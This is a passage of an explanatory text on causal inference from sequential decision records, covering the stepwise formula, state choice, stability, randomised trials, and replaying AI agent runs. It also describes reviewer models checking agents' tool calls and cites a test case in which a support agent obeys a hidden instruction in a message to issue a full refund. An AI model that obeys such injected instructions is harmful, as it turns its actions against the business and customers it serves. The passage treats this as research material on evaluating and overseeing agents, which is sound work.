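Within each row, the complication rate is the same with and without the second drug.

Suppose an analyst wants to compare giving both drugs with giving only the second. Among patients who received the second drug, the complication rate is 90/100 = 0.9 without the first drug and 90/180 = 0.5 with it. The first drug seems to prevent complications because most patients who received the second drug had a fever. Without the first drug, only infected patients have a fever, but after the first drug everyone has one, infected or not.

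Adjusting for fever increases the bias. Among patients with a fever, the complication rate is 1 without the first drug and 0.5 with it, so the apparent benefit grows from 0.4 to 0.5.

The stepwise formula gives the right answer:

- Second drug only: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Both drugs: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

A better-fitting regression would not help. The equation E[Y | A₁, L, A₂] = L − ½A₁ reproduces every row of the table exactly, yet it gives the first drug a coefficient of −½ when that drug has no effect on Y. The coefficient compares patients with the same fever status, but the drug itself changes the chance of a fever. Giving it raises the average of L from 0.5 to 1, which adds 0.5 to the prediction and cancels the −½. The stepwise formula includes this change in L, which the coefficient leaves out.

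Gill and Robins describe the same dilemma in AIDS treatment. The dose of AZT, the first drug, can affect whether a patient develops pneumonia, and the patient's blood oxygen then influences the dose of a second drug. There is a reason to condition on blood oxygen, because it affects the second treatment, but also a reason not to, because it is affected by the first.

Hernán and Robins give a larger example, a hypothetical trial with 32,000 HIV patients in which treatment again has no effect. The first treatment is assigned at random, and the second is more likely for patients with a low CD4 count. Patients treated both times have an average health score (higher is better) 13.3 points lower than patients never treated. Comparing only patients with the same CD4 count still gives a difference of −8, whether the count is low or high. The stepwise formula gives the same average score, 60, for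 always treating (0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44) and never treating (0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52).

The formula is hard to use with many steps because it requires an estimate of every conditional distribution along the way. Analysts usually approximate these with simple statistical models. Gill and Robins warn that in a large sample, these models' errors are enough to make analysts reject the hypothesis of no effect even when it is true. This problem led Robins to develop other methods that test the hypothesis more directly.

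The two-drug example also shows why the choice of state matters. Fever alone is not a Markov state, since the complication rate among patients with a fever depends on whether they took the first drug. An analyst who treats it as one will pool all 300 patients with a fever and find a complication rate of 2/3. Multiplying by the probability of fever gives 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 without the first drug and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 with it, so the drug looks harmful even though it has no effect. The pair (A₁, L) is an adequate state and gives 0.5 with or without the drug. The state can omit the infection because the staff didn't know about it and so couldn't act on it.

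Adjusting for fever is enough to estimate the effect of the second drug on its own, because the staff used only the patient's fever to decide whether to give it. Among patients with a fever, the complication rate is 2/3 with or without the second drug.

### Choosing a state

Conditioning on the full history would avoid this mistake, but for a process with hundreds of steps the analyst needs something smaller. Andersen and Zhao give three conditions on the causal graph under which a chosen state can replace the history in the stepwise formula:

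- **Nested states.** Each state contains only variables from the previous state, the previous action and whatever is new in the record. A variable that the analyst drops cannot come back later.
- **Memorylessness.** Given the current state, the dropped parts of the previous state and action are independent of the new state variables and rewards at the next step.
- **Dynamic back-door.** The state before each action blocks every back-door path from that action to the new state variables and rewards at all later steps.

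With consistency and overlap, these conditions are sufficient. If the state is the full history, nothing is ever dropped, so the first two hold automatically and the result is Robins's formula. In the two-drug example, using fever alone violates memorylessness. (Analysts can partly test memorylessness on the record, but they cannot test the dynamic back-door condition this way.)

Andersen and Zhao's main application is a shipping company that sells container space on weekly departures. Staff set each price after looking at the previous price and the bookings it attracted. In the simplest case, the previous price is an adequate state. They then vary this case in three ways.

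In one version, customers remember last week's price, which affects how much they book. An analysis that uses no state violates memorylessness, and including the previous price in the state fixes this.

In another case, staff hear rumours about competitors' prices and take them into account when choosing actions. Competitors' prices also affect bookings, and nobody records the rumours, so no choice of state from the recorded data can remove the confounding.

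The remaining version involves the capacity of the route, which the company does record. Port congestion reduces capacity and raises the price, and market conditions affect both capacity and bookings. Adding capacity to the state biases the estimated effect of price. In an extreme case, the price has no effect on bookings. Congestion and a weak market each occur half the time, independently, and either one makes capacity low. The price is high exactly when there is congestion, and bookings are poor exactly when the market is weak. Over all weeks, bookings are poor half the time at either price. In weeks with low capacity, they are poor half the time at the high price but always at the low price, because without congestion only a weak market makes capacity low. Adjusting for capacity therefore makes high prices appear to increase bookings.

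Adjusting for a variable can introduce bias even if the variable comes before the action. Hernán and Robins call this M-bias, and point out that you can't tell from the data alone whether adjusting for such a variable removes bias or creates it. Recording more variables makes sequential ignorability easier to defend, but adjusting for all of them may still introduce bias.

Andersen and Zhao also ran a more realistic simulation, in which the company announces a price two weeks before departure and revises it a week later. They trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on 100,000 simulated runs of 500 weeks each. The algorithm's state contained recent first-round prices and bookings, along with rough estimates of demand. The table shows the learned policy's revenue relative to revenue under the staff's own pricing, as each complication gets stronger.

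| Complication | Revenue with the original state | Revenue with a corrected state |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4.4% | not needed |
| Demand persists from week to week | +4.4%, +4.3%, +0.05% | only the full history would do |
| Customers compare the revised price with the last one | −9.3%, −15.0%, −15.5% | +10.1%, +25.7%, +62.0% |
| Staff hear about competitors' prices | +9.7%, −2.3%, −3.4% | none exists |

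The most striking result is in the third row, where omitting the previous revised price from the algorithm's state turns a possible gain of 62% into a loss of more than 15%. That price is a confounder because customers book more when the revised price is lower than the previous one, and the staff know this when they set it. The previous revised price is in the company's records.

In the last row, where hidden confounding was mild, the learned policy still beat the staff by almost 10%, so biased estimates can rank prices well enough to be useful. But a company with only its own records wouldn't know whether its confounding was mild or severe.

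### Why checking each step separately can fail

The dynamic back-door condition covers all later steps. Andersen and Zhao show that checking each action against only the next step is not enough when the state includes earlier actions, even if the environment is memoryless.

Suppose half the patients on a ward are resilient. An experienced doctor can tell which ones but doesn't write it down, and gives a first drug to 90% of resilient patients and 10% of the others. Resilience has no effect on the next morning's chart, but it alone determines who is alive at the end of the week. A coin flip determines who gets a second drug, and neither drug has any effect.

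Checking for confounding one step at a time misses the confounding between the first drug and survival, because it spans both steps. The first drug and the next morning's chart have no common cause. At the second step, the state consists of the chart and the first action, and the coin flip ensures that the second drug has no confounder. Both checks therefore pass, but the stepwise formula gives a survival rate of 0.9 with the first drug and 0.1 without it, when the true rate under intervention is 0.5 either way.

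If the analyst left the first action out of the second state, memorylessness would fail, because that action would still predict survival. Andersen and Zhao prove that checking one step at a time is sufficient if the states exclude previous actions and the other two conditions hold. They think this may be reasonable in some games, but it is hard to defend where past actions have lasting effects, as past prices do on customers.

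In other cases the dynamic back-door condition is stronger than necessary. Suppose some doctors tend to prescribe both drugs and others tend to prescribe neither, and these unrecorded habits affect patients only through the drugs. The habits create a back-door path from the first drug to the outcome through the second, so the condition fails. Andersen and Zhao show that the record still identifies the result of setting both drugs, or of setting only the second. It does not identify the result of setting the first drug and letting the doctors carry on as usual, so identification here depends on the continuation policy. Patients who got the first drug in the record mostly had doctors who would go on to prescribe the second, whereas an intervention would give the first drug to patients of every kind of doctor.

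### Do reinforcement learning researchers assume randomised decisions?

Andersen and Zhao argue that much of the reinforcement learning literature assumes away confounding without saying so. To evaluate a new policy, researchers replace the policy terms in the probability of a trajectory and keep the environment terms, without arguing that the environment would respond to the new policy's actions in the same way as it did to the recorded ones. Andersen and Zhao call the unstated assumption *randomised decisions*. It requires that the state contain every direct cause of the action, and that no hidden variable affect both the action and anything else in the graph. Bareinboim and colleagues similarly complain that the literature mostly takes for granted that the agent's knowledge of the environment matches the environment itself.

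Andersen and Zhao accept that the assumption holds by construction in games and simulators. In CartPole, a standard test problem in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart, the state is the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. If a program acts only on these four numbers, its log is as good as a randomised experiment within each state. The criticism therefore does not affect the field's results in such environments, and Schulte and Poupart's lemma provides the missing justification for agents whose inputs are all recorded.

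The difficulty begins when people apply the same methods to human decisions. A doctor may consider worries that a patient mentions but nobody records. Andersen and Zhao find even the term "behaviour policy" misleading here, because it suggests a rule that depends only on the recorded state. Changing the algorithm doesn't help. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) notes that the stepwise formula, weighting methods and Q-learning all typically rely on sequential ignorability. Without it, analysts may have to settle for bounds on the effect or look for proxies for the hidden confounder.

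Unrecorded information that makes doctors' records hard to interpret can also make their decisions better than an algorithm's. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, note that even a perfect sequential trial finds only the best policy that uses the recorded variables. A doctor who notices how a patient looks or sounds may do better. They propose policies that follow the doctor's decisions up to some point and then switch to an algorithm, which uses the doctor's earlier choices as extra data about the patient. In the hockey example, the coach would infer an injury missing from the record from the athlete's reluctance to shoot. The best policy of this kind does at least as well as both the doctors and the usual optimal algorithm.

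Learning such a policy requires data on what doctors would choose if left alone, which ordinary sequential trials don't collect. Laurendeau and colleagues discuss a trial with 630 back-pain patients that randomised treatment twice but never recorded the physicians' own recommendations. They therefore consider combining the trial with observational data, in which physicians chose the treatment.

### Stability

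Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment*, describe what has to carry over from the record to an intervention without using potential outcomes. They label each way of choosing actions as a *regime*, with o for the regime that produced the record and s for the target policy. *Simple stability* means that each new observation has the same distribution, given the recorded past, in both regimes:

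P(lₜ | earlier observations and actions; o) = P(lₜ | earlier observations and actions; s).

The final outcome counts as the last observation. If stability and overlap hold, an analyst can take the distributions of the observations from the record and those of the actions from the target policy. Averaging over these from the last step back to the first gives the expected outcome under s. The stepwise formula is this calculation written out in full.

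Dawid and Constantinou (2013), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, illustrate the idea with two patients' records. One patient's doctor followed a written strategy. The other patient's doctor happened to choose the same treatments the strategy would have prescribed, but partly because of unrecorded allergies or preferences. The two records could be identical. Stability is the assumption that the same history is followed by the same distribution of results in both situations.

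Stability can fail even when there is no hidden confounder. Dawid and Didelez give the example of extra tutoring at home. Selecting a pupil for tutoring brings procedures and expectations that would differ if the pupil had asked for it, and perhaps again if the parents had. The same tutoring might therefore have different results in the two regimes. Randomising who gets the tutoring would remove any confounding, but it wouldn't show what happens when pupils seek it out.

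Stability is a comparison between two regimes, so data from only one can never establish it. An analyst with data from both could test it directly, but analysts usually study a record because nobody has tried the target policy yet.

Analysts can sometimes derive stability from assumptions that are easier to defend. Dawid and Didelez add hidden variables to the history until stability is plausible for the enlarged history, a condition they call *extended stability*. Analysts can then ignore the hidden variables in two situations. In *sequential randomisation*, the hidden variables don't influence the actions, given the recorded past. The undetected infection in the two-drug example satisfies this condition because it causes complications but the staff can't respond to it. In *sequential irrelevance*, the hidden variables may influence the actions but not any later observation, given the recorded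 past. For example, a doctor's mood might affect prescriptions and nothing else. Sequential irrelevance also requires an overlap condition for the hidden variables, except when all variables are discrete, as Dawid and Constantinou prove. The shop's operating errors fit neither situation because they affect both the manager's order and the day's profit.

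## The view that the action should be randomised or replayed

The shop owner could learn the effect of not ordering, without recording any operating errors, by having the manager flip a coin on each day that began with empty stock and order only on heads. Errors would still affect the day's profit but could no longer affect the order, so days with and without an order would have the same share of errors on average. Mean profit on the no-order days would settle near 0.82, the value under intervention, rather than the 0.1 in the manager's own log.

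Some researchers would rather randomise actions or replay recorded moments than argue about what the record contains. Randomising or replaying creates the independence that sequential ignorability requires.

### Randomising every decision

A micro-randomised trial randomises every decision, so it can involve hundreds of random choices per participant, as *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* notes. An app that randomly decides five times a day whether to send a walking reminder would make 210 such choices for one person in six weeks.

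Let e(h) be the probability that the app sends the reminder after the recorded history h. The designers fix this function in advance. At each decision point the app draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the reminder if the number is below e(h). The random number is unrelated to the person's mood, health or plans, so sequential ignorability holds by design, no matter how many hidden causes the outcome has. Overlap also holds by design if e(h) is never 0 or 1.

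This argument doesn't use the Markov property. The identification proof needed it to replace the history with a small state, but a trial's analyst can condition on as much or as little of the history as the question requires. If the treatment probability never changes, the difference between mean outcomes with and without treatment is an average causal effect. If the probability varies with the history, raw means can mislead, as they did in the hospital example, but the analyst knows the probabilities and can weight the cases accordingly. The choice of conditioning variables then determines only which effect is estimated. In *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments*, conditioning on nothing gives an overall average effect, and conditioning on current circumstances shows how the effect varies with them.

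Randomisation does not guarantee consistency or the absence of interference between participants, so both must still be assumed. A trial also gives no information about moments when treatment is infeasible or inappropriate, such as when the person is driving. The effect depends on the trial's policy, and *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* argues that this is useful to designers, because a positive effect in some context suggests treating more often there than the trial did.

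### Reviewing an AI agent's tool calls

Sawarni and colleagues, in *Knowing When to Intervene*, apply this design to AI agents that use software tools, for example to look up or cancel an order. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the experimental software freezes the proposal and flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, a second model, GPT-6 Luna, reviews the call and can approve or replace it. Otherwise, the call goes ahead without review. The agent's internal state can stay hidden because the coin flip doesn't depend on it.

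The experiment randomises whether a proposed cancellation is reviewed, but the agent still chooses its own tool calls. The experiment can therefore show the effect of the review, but not of cancelling.

The same runs can answer several questions. Suppose that an agent makes three tool calls in every run and that one misunderstanding affects them all. Reviewing any of the calls corrects it. The run succeeds with probability 0.8 if at least one call gets a review, and 0.5 otherwise. Sawarni and colleagues define three effects, which have these values for the first call or for the whole run:

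| Effect | Comparison | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Later reviews still randomised | Review the first call or not, then flip coins for the other two | 0.8 − 0.725 = 0.075 |
| No later reviews | Review the first call or not, then review nothing | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Review policy | Review every call, or never review | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |

The effect is small when later reviews are still randomised, because three-quarters of the runs that miss the first review get a later one. Each of the three calls has an effect of 0.075, and these add up to 0.225, which is less than the gain from reviewing everything, so the value of a policy is not the sum of the effects of its individual actions.

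For the effect with later reviews still randomised, the researchers use *augmented inverse probability weighting*. A prediction model, trained on other runs, estimates the chance of success with and without a review. Each decision then gets the score

m(h, 1) − m(h, 0) + (A/e)(Y − m(h, 1)) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m(h, 0)),

where m is the prediction, A is 1 for a review, Y is the final outcome and e is ½. The average score is the estimate. Suppose the model predicts 0.7 with a review when the truth is 0.8, and correctly predicts 0.6 without one. Its predicted effect is 0.1, which is too low by 0.1. Half of the decisions get a review, and their outcomes exceed the prediction by 0.1 on average. Dividing by ½ doubles this, so over all decisions the correction averages 0.1 and the estimate is 0.2, as it should be. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

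The other two effects are harder to estimate because few runs follow the required continuation. With ten later calls, only one run in 1,024 has no later review. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a *structural nested mean model*, a formula for the effect of one review given features of the history, such as the proposed tool and earlier errors. They fit it by *g-estimation*. They subtract the modelled effects of the current review and of later departures from the intended continuation from each run's outcome, then choose the coefficients that make the remainder unrelated to the current coin flip. The correct coefficients must do this because the coin flip can be related to the outcome only through the effect of the review.

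To get the value of a review policy π, they correct the average outcome of the trial:

V(π) = E[Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) b(Hₜ; π)],

where Hₜ is the history, π(Hₜ) is 1 if the policy calls for a review, and b(Hₜ; π) is the effect of a review at that point when π governs the later ones. In the three-call example, seven runs in eight get at least one review, so the trial's average success rate is 0.7625. For the policy of never reviewing, the formula subtracts 0.3 for a run's first review and nothing for any others. That removes ⅞ × 0.3 = 0.2625 and leaves 0.5, the correct value. The calculation works because the model includes the fact that a second review adds nothing. If the model is wrong about such things, its confidence intervals can be wrong too, despite the randomisation.

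In τ-bench Retail, a simulated customer service desk, each agent completed 2,280 randomised runs. For an agent based on GPT-5 nano, review raised task success both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. Among individual tools, the 95% interval for the effect of review was above zero for cancelling an order and for changing its items, but included zero for changing the payment. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect over all read calls was close to zero, but the effect for calls that read account details was positive.

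The researchers also tested nine review policies directly on GPT-5 nano, with 456 new runs of each. Both the direct results and the model-based estimates showed gains for all nine policies, and eight of the direct results fell within the intervals of the model-based estimates. This check is coarse because, with 456 runs, a success rate near one half has a margin of error of almost five percentage points.

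ToolSandbox simulates a phone with 33 tools, and its score allows partial credit. Each agent completed 3,096 runs. With later reviews still randomised, reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation calls raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, which builds a timestamp from a date and time, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But this tool's calls are one of 49 overlapping groups, and the intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would widen the timestamp interval enough to include zero. Sawarni and colleagues present the tool as a candidate for a separate trial, and the result supports no stronger claim.

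Runs recorded without randomisation can lead to a different conclusion. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression to agents' logs from the same family of benchmarks. On the retail tasks, each additional deviation in an action that changed the environment was associated with up to 96% lower odds of success, which would reduce a 50% success rate to about 4%. Deviations in other actions had little or no association with success. Someone who took these associations as causal effects might review only the calls that change data. However, difficult tasks could cause both more deviations and more failures, and GPT-5 nano did benefit from reviews of calls that only read data.

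### Replaying a run

In a trial, each situation occurs once, but software can often be returned to the same situation many times. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. To find the step responsible for the refund, Shah restores the agent's exact input at a step and keeps everything before it. The model then samples that step again, or the experimenter forces a particular action, and the agent continues to the end. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes to compare with the recorded outcome.

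The difficulty is that the agent also redraws every later step. Mahale's *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* shows the consequences with a chain of four steps. Steps 1 and 3 are coin flips that affect nothing. Step 2 is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 copies the retrieval's result with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The score is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the recorded run both were 1, so the score was 1.

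The differences below compare each replay with the recorded score (first column) and with replays that keep the step and redraw only what follows it (second column).

| Step | Mean score, step redrawn | Change from recorded score | Mean score, step kept | Change from keeping the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.95 | −0.45 |
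| 3 (no effect) | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 4 (copying) | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

The useless first step looks as important as the retrieval when replays are compared with the recorded score, because redrawing the first step also redraws the retrieval. The control replays remove this error. The difference in score between keeping a step and redrawing it is the advantage of the recorded action under the agent's own policy, which is 0.45 for the retrieval.

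Shah instead looks for the last step at which redrawing still detectably changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the chain and got the copying step every time. That step is a reasonable answer to when the outcome became settled, but not to which step contributed most.

Mahale's own method, *common random numbers*, changes one step and reuses the recorded run's random numbers for all later steps. Steps 1 and 3 then have an effect of exactly zero. The method measures how one particular run would have differed if the step had been changed, and it can give zero for a step that matters. In one run in ten, the copying step reverses the retrieval's result. Changing the retrieval then raises one half of the score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the measured effect is zero even though the retrieval affects both halves.

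Redrawing single steps also fails to divide the responsibility when a failure needs two mistakes. Shah tests a model whose published totals imply that each of two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 and that the run fails only if both do. If both went wrong, redrawing either one alone lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3, a reduction of 0.7. These two reductions add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance by only 0.91. A *Shapley value* averages a step's contribution over the cases where the other step is kept (0.7) and where it is redrawn (0.21). This gives 0.455 for each step, and Shah's simulation produced 0.44 and 0.45. The test shows that the calculation works on a model with a known answer, but not that it finds the causes of failures in real agents.

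### What replays of language-model agents have found

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, used control replays to measure what happens when a different model takes over a programming task partway through. For each replay, the software repeated the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment, then let either the new model or the original one continue. The restoration was almost perfect: of 11,702 repeated actions, all but one returned the recorded status code. These are the results for switches 30% of the way through a run:

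| Switch | Next action differs, new model | Next action differs, same model | Extra difference in later actions, 0 to 1 scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large model | 73.9% | 35.2% | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) |
| Large to small model | 76.7% | 5.6% | 0.66 (0.58 to 0.74) |

The same-model column shows why the controls are necessary. The small model changed its next action in over a third of replays with no intervention, even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make the model always choose its most probable output.

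Gonuguntla also tested predicting the result of a switch, instead of running it, from the new model's separate log of the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the actual result was a success. Five cases are very little evidence about outcomes, and there were so few because the original models solved at most 3% of the tasks. The evidence about actions is much stronger, because after an early switch from the small model to the large one, only 3% of the remaining recorded steps matched what happened.

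Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *From Uncertainty to Action*, without such a control. They replayed 1,864 runs from every step but the last, inserting advice or a correction from one of four sources, which produced about 82,000 continuations. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, the average score fell by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for another when the researchers intervened at a random step of a successful run. The researchers interpret this drop as harm caused by the intervention.

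Some or all of the difference between the effects on successful and failed runs may be due to chance. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of continuations from a certain step. Rerunning its successful runs from that step, with no message at all, lowers their average score by 0.3, and rerunning its failed runs raises theirs by 0.7. These changes cancel over all runs, because 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Splitting the runs by their result is another case of selecting on success. The study's online tests avoid this problem because a monitor decides when to intervene based on the run so far, and the score covers all runs. In these tests, task completion in AppWorld rose from 69.0% to 73.6% for one agent and from 65.5% to 66.6% for the other.

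Replays can also help train an agent. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose up to four steps in each training run, restore each one, and let a programming agent try a different action and continue. The difference between the two final results replaces the usual training signal at that step. A single difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, but the training used 24,000 runs. The trained agent solved 41.7% of test problems, compared with 36.7% for an agent trained by the standard method for the same time.

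Single comparisons are much less informative about the effect of one particular step. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, considers an agent that succeeds half the time, with or without an aid. With one independent run in each condition, the agent will succeed without the aid and fail with it on a quarter of tasks. With three runs in each, the aid will still appear harmful on 34% of tasks.

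### Whether the log is already an experiment

A language model normally samples its output at random. Shah therefore treats each action as a random draw whose probabilities depend only on the model's full input (its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and all the messages so far). If so, ordinary logs resemble a micro-randomised trial. Given the input, only the sampler's random numbers determine whether the agent cancels an order or asks another question, and those numbers are unrelated to the customer's hidden circumstances. If the log contains the whole input, the identification proof applies with that input as the state, and nobody needs to run a trial.

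A log may contain only tool calls and their results. Suppose premium customers' requests come with different standing instructions that make the agent more likely to cancel orders, and their problems are also easier to solve. If the log omits those instructions, cancelling will look better than it is. Logs can also omit older messages that the software shortened, notes retrieved from memory, the model version and the sampling settings. According to Mahale, most monitoring tools record enough to put the steps in order, but not enough to repeat one step with the later randomness held fixed.

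Much of the randomness may occur in the model's written reasoning, so that the choice is nearly certain by the time the model writes the tool call. If the reasoning stays in the agent's context, it can also influence later steps directly. For example, if the reasoning mentions that an order has already shipped, the agent will not cancel it and will also give the customer better advice. The sampler randomises the reasoning and the call together, and a log of the call alone doesn't separate their effects.

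At temperature 0 there is no deliberate randomness to use, but some variation remains because the computation can change slightly with the number of requests a server is handling. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature 0 included 80 different texts. But nobody chose the probabilities of this variation, and a busy server might also cause tools to time out, which would make server load a common cause of the action and the outcome.

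Even a perfect log usually contains each long input only once, so it shows only one action for that input. An analyst using the log has to average over many different inputs, whereas a replay can sample repeatedly from the same one.

### When experiments and replays are not possible

Nobody could have randomly exposed copper smelter workers to arsenic, and a hospital can't randomly withhold a drug from patients who clearly need it. Replay requires even more control. Li, Wang and colleagues call an environment *forkable* if any fixed sequence of actions has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. A folder of code can meet this condition, but an experimenter can't return a patient to an earlier state, and an agent can't unsend an email. For this reason, Shah uses imitation tools and excludes real ones with side effects. *Testing Agentic Service Systems*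 (2026) points out that in physical settings an experimenter can only fork a digital reconstruction, so the results depend on its accuracy.

Randomising or replaying actions can also require many runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a programming benchmark and found that an agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each task they counted. If about half of continuations succeed, an experimenter needs roughly 1,600 continuations with each action to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect at one step. Li, Wang and colleagues used 321 processor-hours for their full training run with replays, compared with 188 for the standard method with the same number of ordinary runs. They also restricted training to tasks that gave consistent results when repeated.

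Finally, an agent may be so certain of an action that it never draws another. Redrawing the step gives an effect of exactly zero, which Mahale describes as the absence of a measurement. An experimenter can force a different action, but the agent must then continue from a history it would never have produced, and its later behaviour may be equally unusual. Li, Wang and colleagues skip such steps, so their method gives no estimate for the decisions the agent is most confident about, including any it always gets wrong.

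## Whether the record contains everything that influenced the action

When nobody can randomise an action or replay a decision, the validity of causal estimates from a log depends on whether the log omits a confounder, such as a doctor's impression of a patient or which doctor or program was making the decisions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with three variables to show how much harm one omission can do.

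### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement opens the box with the prize. The record lists which box the expert opened and what was inside, but omits what the expert knew. Half the rows show box 1, half show box 2, and every row shows a prize.

Let θ be the arrangement and a the chosen box. The two probabilities of finding the prize are

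- P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1
- P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½

where the sums run over both arrangements. They differ only in the weights. When the expert opens box 1, the prize is certain to be there, so P(θ | a) puts all its weight on that arrangement. When someone who knows nothing opens box 1, both arrangements remain equally likely.

More rows would not help, because the record would look exactly the same if both boxes always held prizes and the expert chose at random. With a new pair of boxes at each of H steps, an uninformed player would win H prizes in that world and about H/2 in the original one. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove more generally that two environments can produce identical data while the value of the target policy differs between them by an amount proportional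 to the number of steps.

Adding the arrangement to the record removes the confounding, since the second formula is then the ordinary adjustment formula. The data still have a gap, because this expert never opens the wrong box. Ortega and colleagues fill it using the rules of the game. If the expert opened the wrong box one time in ten, an analyst could calculate the ½ from the data alone.

### Models that act on their own predictions

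A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. After training on experts' logs, it can imitate the experts by sampling its next action from its own predictions. Ortega and colleagues show that this can lead to what they call *self-delusion*.

Suppose the prize stays in the same box for several rounds, nobody looks inside until the end, and the expert picks the correct box 90% of the time. A model that observes the expert choosing box 1 should assign probability 0.9 to the prize being there. Now suppose the model makes the choice itself. With no information about the prize's location, it samples box 1 with probability ½. If it picks box 1 and then processes this choice like any other item in the sequence, it will again assign probability 0.9 to the prize being there. Its chance of choosing box 1 in the next round rises to 0.9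 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and if it does choose box 1 again, the probability it assigns to that location rises to 99%, even though it has received no information about where the prize is.

The error lies in the term for the action. After an action a and an observation o, the two ways of updating give

- P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) describes how the expert's choice depends on the arrangement. The model's own choice doesn't depend on the arrangement, so the factor doesn't belong in the update. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

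A model can make this mistake even if it has learned the experts' logs perfectly, because the experts who chose the logged actions knew θ. Ortega and colleagues describe an alternative, an exploration strategy called Thompson sampling, in which the model draws an arrangement from its current beliefs, does what the expert would do in that arrangement, and then updates only on the result. They also show that a model can learn from the training signal which kind of update to make. For the model's own actions, the signal should be based on what the expert would have done at that point.

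Self-delusion is less of a problem when the observations reveal the hidden variable. If a label on the box identified the arrangement, the model's choice would add no information about it. The correction also requires knowing the causal structure. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, it would be right to treat the choice as evidence of where the prize is.

### Bounds that assume nothing

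Deleting severity from the hospital example has a similar result. In the remaining data, survival is 0.66 with the drug and 0.72 without it, a difference of −0.06, but the true effect is +0.15. An analyst who suspects a missing variable can still put limits on the effect.

Half of the patients received the drug. Average survival if everyone had received it is therefore

E[Y(1)] = 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × E[Y(1) | untreated].

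The record contains no information about the last term, but a survival rate must lie between 0 and 1, so E[Y(1)] is between 0.33 and 0.83. Similarly, E[Y(0)] = 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × E[Y(0) | treated] is between 0.36 and 0.86. The effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], is therefore between 0.33 − 0.86 = −0.53 and 0.83 − 0.36 = +0.47.

The economist Charles Manski introduced such bounds in 1990. For a choice between two actions and an outcome between 0 and 1, their width is always 1, half the width of the range possible without the data. They always include zero, and *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes them as too conservative to show which of two actions is better.

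With several decisions, the bounds are even less informative. Suppose a ward decided each day for ten days whether to give a patient a drug, and gave it half the time regardless of earlier decisions. Only one patient in 1,024 would have received it every day. Without assumptions, the data don't show how the other 1,023 would have fared under daily treatment, so the bounds on that policy's average outcome span 99.9% of the possible range.

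### Limiting the influence of the hidden variable

A *sensitivity model* narrows the range by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the action. Kausik and colleagues use a common version based on odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Let π(a | s) be the recorded probability of the action in state s, and π(a | s, u) its probability when the hidden variable has the value u. The assumption is

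1/Γ ≤ odds of a given s and u / odds of a given s ≤ Γ.

With Γ = 1, the hidden variable does not influence the action. In the hospital, the odds of treatment are 1 overall, 4 for severe patients and ¼ for mild ones, so the model holds with Γ = 4.

To turn this into bounds, write the effect of setting the action as a weighted average of recorded outcomes:

E[Y | do(a), s] = E[wY | a, s], with w = π(a | s)/π(a | s, u).

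Each case with the action counts for more if the action was unusual for a case of its kind. The weights average 1, and the limit on the odds implies

π(a | s) + (1 − π(a | s))/Γ ≤ w ≤ π(a | s) + Γ(1 − π(a | s)).

For the hospital, this gives weights from 0.625 to 2.5. The true weights for treated patients are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for severe cases and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for mild ones. Without the severity column, an analyst can't tell which patients should get which weight and can only look for the most extreme assignments.

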